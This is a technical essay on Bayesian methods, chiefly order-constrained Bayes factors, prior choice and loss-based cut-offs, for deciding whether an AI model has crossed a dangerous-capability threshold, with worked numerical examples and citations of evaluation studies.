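Heck and colleagues describe another surprising effect of the prior share. Suppose the constraint is a success rate of at most 0.8, and the AI model gets 19 of 25 tasks right, or 76%. The score satisfies the constraint, but the Bayes factor for the constraint is 0.93, which slightly favours the unconstrained model. The constraint's share fell from 0.8 under the flat prior to 0.75 under the posterior, because many of the success rates that satisfy the constraint are far too low to explain a score of 76%. When the threshold is high, a score slightly below it can therefore be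 weak evidence that the AI model is above it.

### Normalized maximum likelihood

Heck and colleagues compared the Bayes factor with normalized maximum likelihood, a method from research on data compression. This method scores a hypothesis by taking the probability of the observed data at the hypothesis's best-fitting value and dividing it by the sum of the corresponding maximum probabilities for every possible data set. The division penalises a hypothesis that could fit almost any data. They used a version weighted to match the flat prior, and compared a constrained model with the unconstrained one.

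The two methods differ most when the data satisfy the constraint. The best-fitting value is then the same with and without the constraint, so the score depends only on the penalties, which don't depend on the data. For the constraint θ ≥ 0.5, a model that wins 21 of 40 comparisons gets the same score as a model that wins all 40, but the Bayes factor over the unconstrained model is 1.24 for the first and almost 2 for the second.

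The methods also sometimes support different hypotheses. With 20 observations, Heck and colleagues found that this happened for 5% of possible data sets when the constraint was θ ≤ 0.2, 10% when it was θ ≤ 0.5 and 15% when it was θ ≤ 0.8. With 1,000 observations, it happened for less than 2%. In all these cases the evidence was weak under both methods, so the choice of method would rarely reverse a well-supported verdict.

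For a threshold decision, it seems better to use a measure that distinguishes 21 wins from 40 wins. Normalized maximum likelihood can also do this if the evaluator uses it to compare "above" with "below". The penalties are equal by symmetry, so in the standard version the result is the likelihood at the best-fitting value above 0.5 divided by the likelihood at 0.5. For 26 wins this is 0.131 / 0.021, or 6.2. The Bayes factor is much larger, at 33, because normalized maximum likelihood compares only the best-fitting value under each hypothesis and ignores how much of the "below" range fits the data poorly.

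### Ties

Suppose the evaluator runs 60 comparisons, and the model wins 26, loses 14 and ties 20. The Bayes factor depends on how ties count toward the threshold.

| The model has crossed if it | Count | Bayes factor for "crossed" over "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| Wins more often than it loses | 26 of 40 | 33 |
| Wins more than half of all comparisons | 26 of 60 | 0.18 |
| Wins or ties more than half of all comparisons | 46 of 60 | More than 70,000 |

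(The numbers are constructed, with a flat prior for each proportion.)

For the first definition, the evaluator can drop the ties because, with a flat prior over the three outcomes, the number of ties has no effect on the posterior for the share of decisive comparisons that the model wins. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same threshold, since wins plus half the ties exceed half the total exactly when wins exceed losses. However, the evaluator shouldn't treat the 20 ties as 10 wins and 10 losses, which would give 36 wins out of 60 and lower the Bayes factor to 15.

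Evaluators who drop ties need to plan for more comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) drops them and calls this a best-case analysis, since each decisive judgement carries the most information about direction. If a third of comparisons end in ties, an evaluator who needs 270 decisive results has to run about 405.

Published results are easy to misread for the same reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that experts in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than a human expert's in just under half of 1,320 tasks. The human experts therefore won most of the comparisons outright, though the figure can be mistaken for parity.

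Ties can also come from an unreliable judge. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had a language model judge 1,200 pairs of research ideas in both orders and recorded a tie in the 250 cases where the judge's preference changed with the order. These ties reflect the judge's inconsistency and are not evidence that the two ideas were equally good.

### Several opponents

An evaluator may have results against several opponents, such as two groups of experts and an earlier model. The Bradley-Terry model combines them by giving each competitor i a strength uᵢ. The probability that i beats j depends only on the difference:

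P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

The odds that i beats j are then e^(uᵢ − uⱼ), so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Suppose a new model beats an earlier one in 30 of 40 comparisons, odds of 3 to 1, and the earlier model beat experts in 16 of 40, odds of 2 to 3. Even if nobody has compared the new model with the experts directly, the estimated odds that it beats them are 3 × 2/3, or 2 to 1, a win probability of about 0.67.

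This indirect evidence is much weaker than a direct test because the errors in both steps add up. The 80 comparisons in the example give about as much information about how the new model compares with the experts as 19 direct comparisons would. The indirect estimate also assumes that a single strength for each competitor explains all its matches. If judges preferred the new model to the earlier one because of its formatting, and experts format their work equally well, the estimate would overstate the new model's chances against the experts.

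One check is whether the pairwise results are consistent with a single ranking. In *What Proves You Wrong*, every higher-ranked model beat every lower-ranked one head to head, so a single scale fits those results well. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also compares its reference models with each other, to learn how a judge's preferences relate to differences in capability before placing a new model among them.

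The constraint is now that the AI model's strength exceeds the experts' strength, and the formula stays the same. The evaluator draws many sets of strengths from the prior and the posterior, and finds the share of each in which the AI model is stronger. If the constraint is that the AI model is stronger than all three opponents, and the prior treats all four competitors alike, the prior share is 1/4. The Bayes factor over the unconstrained statistical model then can't exceed 4.

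A prior is useful here even to people who dislike priors, because the ordinary estimate of a model's strength is infinite if the model wins every comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the ordinary estimate may not exist when the results don't connect the competitors well enough, and that Bayesian methods deal with this by adding prior information.

In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) tested proposed priors against four criteria. Two of these are that swapping the competitors' names should make no difference and that removing a competitor should leave the prior for the others unchanged. The latter matters for threshold decisions because a developer shouldn't be able to change a verdict by listing an extra opponent that never plays. Whelan shows that two kinds of prior meet all four. The simpler one gives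 each competitor's strength an independent normal distribution. With a standard deviation of about 1.3, this is close to a flat prior on the win probability between any two competitors.

For ties and for advantages from being shown first, *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) provides software with extensions of the model.

### Does the prior decide the result?

Bayes factors depend on the choice of prior, which is a common objection to them. An evaluator can measure how much the choice matters by repeating the calculation with several reasonable priors. The table shows the results for 26 wins out of 40 and, for contrast, for 4 wins out of 4. A Beta(a, a) prior is symmetrical around 0.5, and a larger value of a represents a stronger belief that the model is close to expert level.

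| Prior | Middle 95% of the prior | Bayes factor, 26 of 40 | Bayes factor, 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.03 to 0.98 | 33 | 31 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.21 to 0.79 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.35 to 0.65 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.40 to 0.60 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

All the Bayes factors are for "above" over "below". With the flat prior, four wins out of four are almost as strong evidence as 26 out of 40. But the evidence from the four comparisons mostly disappears under a prior that puts more weight on the model being close to expert level. The evidence from 40 comparisons holds up better, although its Bayes factor still varies sixfold across the priors, which is enough to change a verdict. With even prior odds and a Beta(50, 50) prior, 26 wins out of 40 leave a 15% chance that the model is below the threshold.

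A prior that favours one side can move the Bayes factor towards the other. An evaluator who expects a weak model might choose Beta(2, 4), which gives "above" a prior probability of 19%. This raises the Bayes factor to 60, while Beta(4, 2), which favours a strong model, lowers it to 13. The Bayes factor rises under Beta(2, 4) mainly because, within "above", this prior puts less weight on very strong models than the flat prior does, and so gives 26 wins a higher probability (about 7.5% against 4.7%). The sceptical evaluator still ends up less convinced of "above", with a posterior probability of 93% against 98% under Beta(4, 2).

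The prior therefore sets both the odds between "above" and "below" and how probability is spread within each. Readers can substitute their own odds and keep the published Bayes factor, but they need to recalculate it if they disagree about the spread. Paroli and Consonni compare ordered constraints with exact equality. In that setting, they object to diffuse priors because these "waste" probability on values far from equality. They vary how strongly the prior concentrates around equality and treat a conclusion as robust if it hardly changes.

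An evaluator can also report the Bayes factor under the weights least favourable to the main hypothesis. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes this for process tracing, a method for studying causes in individual cases. In its running example, the Bayes factor is 20.67 with equal weights on the rival hypothesis's possible values and 2.73 with the least favourable weights. For 26 wins out of 40, the least favourable weighting puts all the weight for "below" just under 0.5. The Bayes factor is then 2.2, the same as in the test against "exactly 0.5", so the range is 2.2 to 33.

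Collecting more results is the best answer to the objection. If the model won 260 of 400 comparisons, the same proportion as before, the Bayes factor would be about 10 million even in this worst case. More data can't help if both of the evaluator's hypotheses allow only win rates right next to 0.5, because they then make the same predictions and the Bayes factor is always 1. Choosing a margin avoids that problem. The evaluator should also register the prior and the alternative priors for the sensitivity analysis along with the hypotheses.

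### Published applications

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have used an order-constrained Bayes factor to decide whether an AI model had crossed a capability threshold. Researchers use its components elsewhere. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, a study of AI tools for designers, reports Bayes factors for one direction, such as sketching above text, against the opposite direction.

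The closest published threshold decision is probably Amazon's, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether a pre-release model helped 527 non-experts plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used internet search, another used the model, and a third started with search and revised its plans with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

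Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised plans. Only the radiological domain met these criteria. Amazon then added safeguards and training, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a retest.

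The test for new plans was a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which assesses roughly whether a random plan made with the model tends to outscore a random plan made without it. An evaluator could therefore use the same kind of data to compare the hypothesis that this win probability is above 0.5 with the hypothesis that it is below 0.5. This would add information for the domains that did not pass, where the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect, with only 35 to 49 participants per group in each domain.

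Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, use mathematics closer to this Bayes factor but don't apply it to a safety threshold. They ranked six OpenAI models by their scores on 50 questions, then calculated the posterior probability that a new model belonged in each of the seven possible places in the ranking. With all 50 questions, the method put DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most probable place for the other test models had a probability of at least 65%, but with 10 or fewer, the highest probability for DeepSeek-R1 fell below 50%.

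These posterior probabilities convert easily to Bayes factors. If each of seven places has a prior probability of 1/7, the prior odds for any one place are 1/6. A posterior probability of 65% gives posterior odds of 1.86, so the Bayes factor for that place over the other six combined is about 11. Replacing one of the reference models with a group of experts would turn the method into a threshold test.

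*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the deployment decision on Bayesian evidence and the relative losses from deploying an unsafe model and delaying a safe one. Its hypotheses use assumed rates of harm, such as one in a hundred, instead of an order constraint.

Anthropic's recent decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why these methods are hard to apply to the most serious thresholds. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that a crossing is unlikely, but finds that the conclusion relies heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic would need to recruit more experts and have them compare outputs blind before a Bayes factor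 could add much to their opinions.

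## Order-constrained tests for graded results and several comparison groups

Pairwise results show which of two outputs is better but not how good either one is. Evaluators can learn this by having experts grade each output, for example from 1 (useless) to 4 (better than most experts could manage). The Bayes factor still comes from posterior and prior shares, but evaluators now need a statistical model of the grades. The choice of prior also matters more, because a flat prior on grades can strongly favour one verdict before anyone has graded an output.

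### What an average grade assumes

The simplest approach is to average the grades. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although the grades only give an order. In a hypothetical example, model A gets grade 2 for 60% of its outputs and grade 3 for the rest, and model B gets grade 1 for 60% and grade 4 for the rest. A averages 2.4 and B averages 2.2. If the top grade counted as 5 instead of 4, B would average 2.6 and score higher than A.

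The same thing happens with real models. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) scored language models' answers to mathematics problems under several rubrics that weighted correctness, formatting and misplaced confidence differently. The same model came first under every rubric they selected, but some models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

Averaging graded results can cause errors such as false alarms, missed differences and even reversals of which group is better, according to Bürkner and Vuorre's *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (2019). Averaging over several graded questions doesn't remove these errors. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke write that there is no sure way to detect them from an analysis of averages. Other statisticians defend averages, arguing that standard tests usually remain reliable despite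 such violations of their assumptions.

If the model has a larger share of outputs than the experts at grade 2 or above, at grade 3 or above, and at grade 4, its average score is higher under any scoring that rises with the grade. An evaluator can test these three inequalities together as an order constraint. With independent flat priors on the two groups' grade distributions, the constraint has a prior probability of 1/4. The reverse ordering also has a prior probability of 1/4, and in the remaining half neither group leads at all three cutoffs.

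### Grades as categories

The Dirichlet-multinomial model treats the four grades as categories with unknown shares π₁, π₂, π₃ and π₄, which add up to 1. It assumes that each output's grade is an independent draw from these shares. The model does not use the order of the grades until the evaluator states a constraint.

The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter αₖ for each grade. The parameter works like a number of imaginary outputs at that grade, so updating it only requires adding the real ones. If nₖ of n outputs get grade k, the new parameter is αₖ + nₖ, and the estimated share is

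(αₖ + nₖ) / (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + n)

Suppose that a model has crossed the threshold if at least 10% of its outputs reach the top two grades. Only the combined share θ = π₃ + π₄ matters, and its prior is a Beta(α₃ + α₄, α₁ + α₂) distribution. A flat Dirichlet prior sets every α to 1, which gives Beta(2, 2). The prior probability that the model has not crossed is then

P(θ < 0.1) = 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028

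So the flat prior gives "crossed" a probability of 97.2% before the evaluator sees any results. The prior odds are 0.972 / 0.028, or 34.7 to 1. For a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of "crossed", the posterior odds must therefore be about 347 to 1, a probability of 99.7%.

Suppose instead that the data favour "not crossed" by 10 to 1. The posterior odds are still about 3.5 to 1 for "crossed", a probability of 78%. An evaluator who looked only at the posterior probability would conclude that the model had probably crossed, even though the results are fairly strong evidence that it had not.

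The flat prior does this because its mean puts a quarter of outputs at each grade, and so half in the top two. The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the grades. Splitting each of the bottom two grades in two makes six grades, and a flat prior over those gives "crossed" a probability of 91.9% instead of 97.2%, though the definition of a dangerous output is the same.

### Choosing a prior that leaves the question open

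The evaluator can avoid this by first choosing a prior for θ, then dividing its parameters among the grades. Under a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability that θ exceeds 0.1 is 0.9^b, which equals one half when b is about 6.58. Dirichlet parameters of 3.29, 3.29, 0.5 and 0.5 give this prior.

Equal prior odds are not enough, however, because the Bayes factor also depends on how the prior spreads probability within each hypothesis. The table shows the Bayes factor for "crossed" over "not crossed" under two hypothetical results.

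| Prior for θ | Prior probability of "crossed" | 6 of 40 outputs in the top two grades | 10 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2), from the flat Dirichlet | 97.2% | 0.45 | 37 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat for θ itself | 90% | 0.90 | 61 |
| Beta(1, 6.58) | 50% | 4.6 | 186 |

Six of 40 is 15%, which is above the threshold, but it counts as evidence against a crossing under the first prior. The average rate of top grades for a crossed model is about 50% under that prior, and 15% is much closer to 10%. Reweighting the second prior to give each hypothesis a probability of one half would leave its Bayes factor at 0.90, since the spread within each hypothesis would stay the same.

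Under the third prior, a model that has crossed the threshold is equally likely to have a share below or above 19%. That seems more realistic for a threshold of 10%, particularly if earlier models were below it. An evaluator can check a prior before the test by simulating sets of grades from it and asking whether a real model could plausibly produce them. With 10 of 40 outputs in the top grades, the data support "crossed" by more than 30 to 1 under all three priors, so the choice of prior matters much less.

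### Several attempts at each question

Hariri and colleagues extend the Dirichlet model to tests in which a model attempts each question several times. They give every question its own set of grade shares. With four grades, a flat prior and N attempts, the estimated share at grade k on one question is

(1 + nₖ) / (4 + N)

The evaluator multiplies each grade's share by a weight, adds up the results and averages the totals over the questions. Weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the average share in the top two grades. Hariri and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the posterior standard deviation, so no simulation is needed.

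This method was designed mainly to rank models. A flat prior does no harm there, because it changes every model's estimate in the same way and leaves the ranking identical to one based on average scores. But it can be badly misleading when the estimate is compared with a threshold. Suppose a model attempts 40 questions once each and never reaches the top two grades. Its estimated share of answers in those grades is 2/5 on every question, so the overall estimate is 40%, with a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points. The evaluator would conclude with near certainty that the model was above a 10% threshold.

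Hariri and colleagues used 80 attempts per question in their experiments, and with that many, the same model's estimate would be 2/84, or 2.4%. An evaluator who can run only a few attempts needs a better prior, or a model that pools information across questions about how often the AI system reaches each grade.

Results from an earlier version of a system can inform the prior. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models and updated versions of them, then added the old versions' results to the prior. This improved the ranking when there were few new results. But with 16 old attempts per question, the ranking became worse than with a flat prior once enough new results came in. Old results from a weaker model would also pull down the new model's estimate, which could lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that it is below a capability threshold.

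### A hidden quality with cut points

The ordinal probit model makes use of the order of the grades. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality on a continuous scale, and that graders divide this scale at cut points τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃. An output below τ₁ gets grade 1, one between τ₁ and τ₂ gets grade 2, and so on. If a group's hidden quality has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

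P(grade = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the lowest grade the second term is 0, and for the highest grade the first term is 1. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and cut points of −1 and 1 around grade 2, for example, the probability of that grade is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

The hidden scale has no natural zero or unit, so the evaluator fixes the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1 for one group. The threshold "at least 10% in the top two grades" becomes

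μ ≥ τ₂ − 1.28σ

because 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

With one group, three cut points can reproduce any four shares, so the probit model differs from the Dirichlet model only in its prior. When several groups share the same cut points, the probit model has fewer unknowns. For three groups, the Dirichlet model has nine free shares, while the simplest probit model has five unknowns (the three cut points and the distances of two groups from the third). The probit model is therefore more precise if its assumptions hold, and results at the common grades can improve its estimate for a rare one.

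Bürkner and Vuorre apply the model to a survey in which 829 Americans rated, on a four-point scale, whether the government should fund stem-cell research. Religious liberals' hidden opinion was 0.31 standard deviations more favourable than that of religious moderates, and fundamentalists' was 0.24 less favourable. These estimates imply that 40% of liberals would choose the top rating and 6% the bottom one. The actual figures were 42% and 8%, so a single shift in opinion fits reasonably well but underestimates both shares by two percentage points.

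Bürkner and Vuorre also fitted a model that lets the difference between groups vary from grade to grade. In that model, liberals differed from moderates mainly in preferring the top rating to the one below it. An AI model could show a similar pattern if it produced outstanding outputs more often than experts did but poor ones just as often.

A third kind of model, the sequential model, suits tasks with stages, where an output can reach grade 3 only after passing the requirements for grades 1 and 2. It estimates the chance of passing each stage separately. It might suit a cyberattack exercise in which the grade records how far the AI model got.

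### When the two models disagree

The models are most likely to give different results when quality varies much more in one group than in another. In the constructed example below, the cut points are 1, 2 and 3. The AI model is worse than the experts on average, but its quality varies twice as much.

| | Experts | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden quality | 0 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
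| Share at grade 2 or above | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| Share at grade 3 or above | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Share at grade 4 | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Average grade | 1.18 | 1.37 |

The AI model has crossed the 10% threshold, but an evaluator who tested whether its mean hidden quality exceeded the experts' would conclude the opposite. Liddell and Kruschke warn about this kind of reversal, but here the average grade is the better guide to danger. Attackers can discard poor outputs, so the constraint should apply to the share of outputs in the dangerous grades, whichever statistical model the evaluator uses.

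A probit model that assumed equal standard deviations would also fit these data badly. It requires the gap between the groups to be the same at every cut point, but converting the shares in the table to positions on a standard normal scale gives gaps of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. Most of the outputs are near the lowest cut point, so a single fitted gap would probably understate the AI model's share in the top two grades. Bürkner and Vuorre show how to let the standard deviation vary between groups, which would solve this problem.

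The Dirichlet model avoids these assumptions but can't use the lower grades to estimate the probability of the highest one. In 40 outputs, the AI model would produce only one or two at grade 4. A probit model could give a narrower estimate, but that estimate would depend on the hidden distribution having a normal tail. The Dirichlet model seems safer when the threshold depends on grades that appear fairly often. For very rare grades, the evaluator could calculate the Bayes factor under both models and collect more outputs if the results conflict. Both models also treat the grades as correct, although graders often disagree.

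### Testing an order of three groups

With several comparison groups, the evaluator can test a complete ordering, such as novices below the model and the model below experts. "Below" could mean having a smaller share of outputs in the top two grades. A prior that treats the three groups alike gives each of their six possible orderings a probability of 1/6.

Suppose the posterior share of the stated ordering is 80%. (These numbers are constructed.) Its Bayes factor over the unconstrained model is 0.80 / (1/6), or 4.8, out of a possible maximum of 6. Over all the other orderings combined, it is

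(0.80 / 0.20) / ((1/6) / (5/6)) = 4 / 0.2 = 20

Neither figure is quite what a developer needs if the threshold is expert level, as becomes clear when the remaining 20% is divided among the other orderings:

| Ordering, lowest to highest | Prior share | Posterior share | Posterior share / prior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, model, experts | 1/6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Novices, experts, model | 1/6 | 17% | 1.0 |
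| Model, novices, experts | 1/6 | 3% | 0.18 |
| The other three | 1/2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Of the orderings with any real support, only the second would mean that the model had crossed the threshold. The Bayes factor for the first ordering over the second is 4.8 / 1.02, or 4.7. Most of the apparent strength of the Bayes factor of 20 comes from ruling out orderings that nobody believed. The Bayes factor for "model below experts", regardless of where the novices rank, is 83 / 17, or about 4.9.

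A full ordering is more useful as a check on the test. If experts do not clearly score above novices, the tasks or the grading probably don't measure expertise, and a comparison with the model would mean little. The ordering also fits a threshold with two levels, where beating novices triggers one set of safeguards and beating experts triggers another.

### Calculating the shares by simulation

There is rarely a convenient formula for the posterior share of an ordering, but a computer can estimate it by repeating three steps:

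1. Draw a set of four grade shares for each group from that group's posterior Dirichlet distribution.
2. Add up the shares of the top two grades in each group.
3. Record whether the three totals are in the stated order.

The proportion of posterior draws in the right order estimates the posterior share. Symmetry often gives the prior share exactly. With the probit model, sampling software produces draws of the cut points, means and standard deviations, and the evaluator uses them to calculate each group's top-two share.

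With 10,000 draws, a posterior share of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and the Bayes factor of 20 has a standard error of about 0.5. The estimate becomes less reliable when almost every draw satisfies the constraint. If all 10,000 do, the estimated Bayes factor over the other orderings is infinite, but the evaluator can conclude only that those orderings probably have a combined posterior share below 0.03%, and therefore that the Bayes factor is probably above roughly 16,000.

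Rare constraints cause the opposite problem, because few prior draws satisfy them. Seven groups have 5,040 possible orderings, so 10,000 prior draws would contain a particular ordering only about twice. The evaluator can instead add the inequalities one at a time, estimating how often the first holds, then how often the second holds among draws that satisfy the first, and so on, and then multiplying these proportions. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) presents improved methods for complicated constraints on category probabilities and an R package, multinomineq, for applying them.

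The evaluator should also check that the prior treats the groups alike. Probit software often describes two groups by their differences from a third, the reference group. If the AI model is the reference and the two differences have independent priors centred on zero, the prior probability that novices are below it and experts above it is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The 1/4 applies to an ordering of hidden means, or of top-two shares if the standard deviations are equal. A posterior share of 80% for this ordering then gives a Bayes factor of 12 over the other orderings instead of 20.

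### Testing whether groups are equal

Some questions involve equality as well as order. In an uplift trial, for example, the evaluator may want to know whether novices with the model do better than novices without it or whether the two groups do equally well. The ratio of shares can't answer this directly, because under a continuous prior the probability that two rates are exactly equal is zero both before and after seeing the data, so the ratio is 0/0.

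Paroli and Consonni compare two solutions using a survey of 1,985 school students. Of the 1,280 students who had a low opinion of their own strengths and resources, 220 (17.2%) had recently been sent out of class for their behaviour, compared with 96 (13.6%) of the 705 who had a high opinion. The hypothesis was that the rate is higher among students with a low opinion.

Klugkist and colleagues had earlier analysed these data by replacing "equal" with "about equal", meaning that the difference is smaller than some tolerance. Their Bayes factors against the unconstrained model were 1.97 for "higher" and 2.59 for "about equal". Paroli and Consonni object that the tolerance is an arbitrary extra choice. With flat priors on the two rates, the Bayes factor for "about equal" rises from about 2.6 with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points to 3 with 1 point and 8 with 5 points.

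Paroli and Consonni instead treat equality as a separate statistical model in which both groups have the same rate. They concentrate the unconstrained model's prior around equality by generating imaginary results for both groups assuming equal rates, using these to update a flat prior, and averaging the updated priors over the possible imaginary results. A larger imaginary sample concentrates the prior more. Consonni and Paroli (2017), in *Objective Bayesian Comparison of Constrained Analysis of Variance Models*, first used this approach to compare average scores.

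They varied the size of the imaginary sample for the students from zero to that of the real sample. The data favoured "equal" over "higher" by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. With even prior odds, this gives "equal" a probability of 57% to 61%.

Even this slight preference may be overstated. With no imaginary results, Paroli and Consonni report a Bayes factor of 1.54 for "higher" over the unconstrained model, but calculating it directly from the counts gives almost 2, as Klugkist and colleagues found. With that value, "equal" is ahead by only about 1.2 to 1. The same data favour "higher" over "lower" by about 50 to 1, so they provide strong evidence about the direction of any difference but almost none about whether a difference exists.

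A hypothesis can also combine equality and order constraints, for example that two panels of experts are equally good and that the model is better than both. *Bayes factor testing of equality and order constraints on measures of association* (2018) evaluates the equality first and then the order constraint given that the equality holds, so the calculation needs no tolerance around equality.

If the developer has stated a margin for a capability threshold, the evaluator can use it as the tolerance that defines "about equal", so the tolerance need not be arbitrary. The hypothesis is then that any uplift is small enough to ignore, which is closer to what the developer needs to know than whether the uplift is exactly zero.

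## Setting the evidence cut-offs and acting on an inconclusive result

To reach a verdict, the evaluator compares the Bayes factor with two cut-offs. The verdict is "crossed" if the Bayes factor is above the upper cut-off, "not crossed" if it is below the lower one, and "inconclusive" if it is in between. Evaluators can take both cut-offs from scientific convention or calculate them from how bad a false "crossed" and a false "not crossed" would each be. The developer also has to decide what to do with a model whose result is inconclusive, as Anthropic did in 2025 and OpenAI did in 2026.

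### Conventional cut-offs

The usual cut-offs come from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose scale for Bayes factors has steps at about 3 and 10. Many researchers treat a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence for a hypothesis, one above 10 as strong evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, which covers experiments that compare two versions of a product, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) count a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of "no effect" as positive evidence that a change does nothing.

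Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) sorted their results into the same three categories in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after giving them articles about AI. In the group that read warnings about AI's dangers, the Bayes factor was 3.27 in favour of no change in how responsible people held developers for harm. Hou and colleagues counted this as evidence for little or no change. With even prior odds, it leaves a 23% chance that opinions did change.

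That is acceptable in a survey, where a later study can correct the mistake. An evaluator who cleared a model on the same strength of evidence would accept a 23% chance of a false clearance. The convention is the same in both situations because it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. It also sets the same standard for both definite verdicts, although a false clearance may be far worse than a false alarm.

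*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* proposes a stricter, two-part cut-off for process tracing. A researcher accepts the main hypothesis only if the Bayes factor is at least 20 with equal weights on the rival hypothesis's possible values, and above 1 with the weights least favourable to the main hypothesis. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 20 means the rival has a probability of just under 5%. The second part guards against a large Bayes factor that comes mostly from rival values nobody believed. In the earlier example of 40 comparisons with experts, 26 wins pass both parts, with Bayes factors of 33 and 2.2. With 25 wins, the Bayes factors are 16 and 1.3, so the result fails the first part.

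This rule was a response to disagreements about qualitative evidence. In the paper's example, two researchers look at the same twelve observations and agree that nine favour the main hypothesis. One considers each observation strong evidence and gets a Bayes factor of 156,250, while the other considers them weak and gets 15. Counting only which side each observation favours avoids this dispute. Experts who judge a model from benchmarks, interviews and attempted attacks could easily disagree in the same way. But a plain count would give a working cyberattack no more weight than a good benchmark score, so they would probably want to give decisive observations extra weight, as the paper allows.

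### Two actions, one cut-off

To calculate a cut-off from costs, suppose that a false clearance costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5, in any unit. (These costs are constructed.) Let p be the probability, after the test, that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer can only clear the model or apply the full safeguards, the expected costs of error are

clear: 100 × p

apply safeguards: 5 × (1 − p)

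Clearing the model is the cheaper choice when 100p is at most 5(1 − p), which means

p / (1 − p) ≤ 5/100 = 1/20

A false clearance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the loss ratio is 20. The developer should clear the model only if the odds that it has crossed the threshold are at most one over the loss ratio. Here those odds are 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%.

With only two actions there is no inconclusive region, so a model with a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold gets the verdict "crossed". Applying the safeguards is the right decision given these losses, but the verdict will mislead an outsider who reads it as a statement about the model's ability, because the model probably hasn't crossed.

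### Deferral as a third action

When the evidence is inconclusive, developers usually have another option, such as running more tests or applying safeguards provisionally. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the corresponding rule for character-recognition machines, which could decline to classify a letter that was too blurred, a choice called the reject option.

Suppose that deferral costs 1, including the extra tests and any mistakes that follow them. Deferral is cheaper than clearing the model when 1 < 100p, or p > 1%. It is cheaper than the verdict "crossed" when 1 < 5(1 − p), or p < 80%. In general, the developer should defer when

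cost of deferral / cost of a false clearance < p < 1 − cost of deferral / cost of a false alarm

The inconclusive region is therefore 1% to 80% in this example. It exists only because the loss from deferring is small. If that loss were 5, deferring would never minimize expected loss, and the rule would again have a single cut-off at 4.8%.

Each cut-off for the Bayes factor is the posterior odds at that limit divided by the prior odds. A 1% probability of a crossing means odds of 99 to 1 against, and an 80% probability means odds of 4 to 1 in favour.

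| Prior probability of a crossing | Bayes factor needed for "not crossed" | Bayes factor needed for "crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 | 76 |
| 20% | 25 | 16 |
| 50% | 99 | 4 |
| 80% | 396 | 1 |

(Each Bayes factor is in favour of the verdict at the top of its column.)

If the prior odds are even, the developer needs about 25 times as much evidence to clear a model as to conclude that it has crossed the threshold. If the prior probability that the model has crossed is 80%, the developer should apply the safeguards before running any tests, and if it is below 1%, the developer could clear the model without a test. A developer could therefore clear a model just by choosing a low prior. It would be safer to have outside experts set the prior, and to register it along with the costs.

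The next table applies several sets of cut-offs to the earlier test with 40 comparisons, a threshold of 0.5, a flat prior and no ties. It also extends the two-part rule symmetrically to "not crossed".

| Cut-offs | "Not crossed" | Inconclusive | "Crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 3 | 17 wins or fewer | 18 to 22 | 23 or more |
| 1/10 and 10 | 15 or fewer | 16 to 24 | 25 or more |
| Two-part rule | 14 or fewer | 15 to 25 | 26 or more |
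| 1/99 and 4, from costs | 12 or fewer | 13 to 22 | 23 or more |

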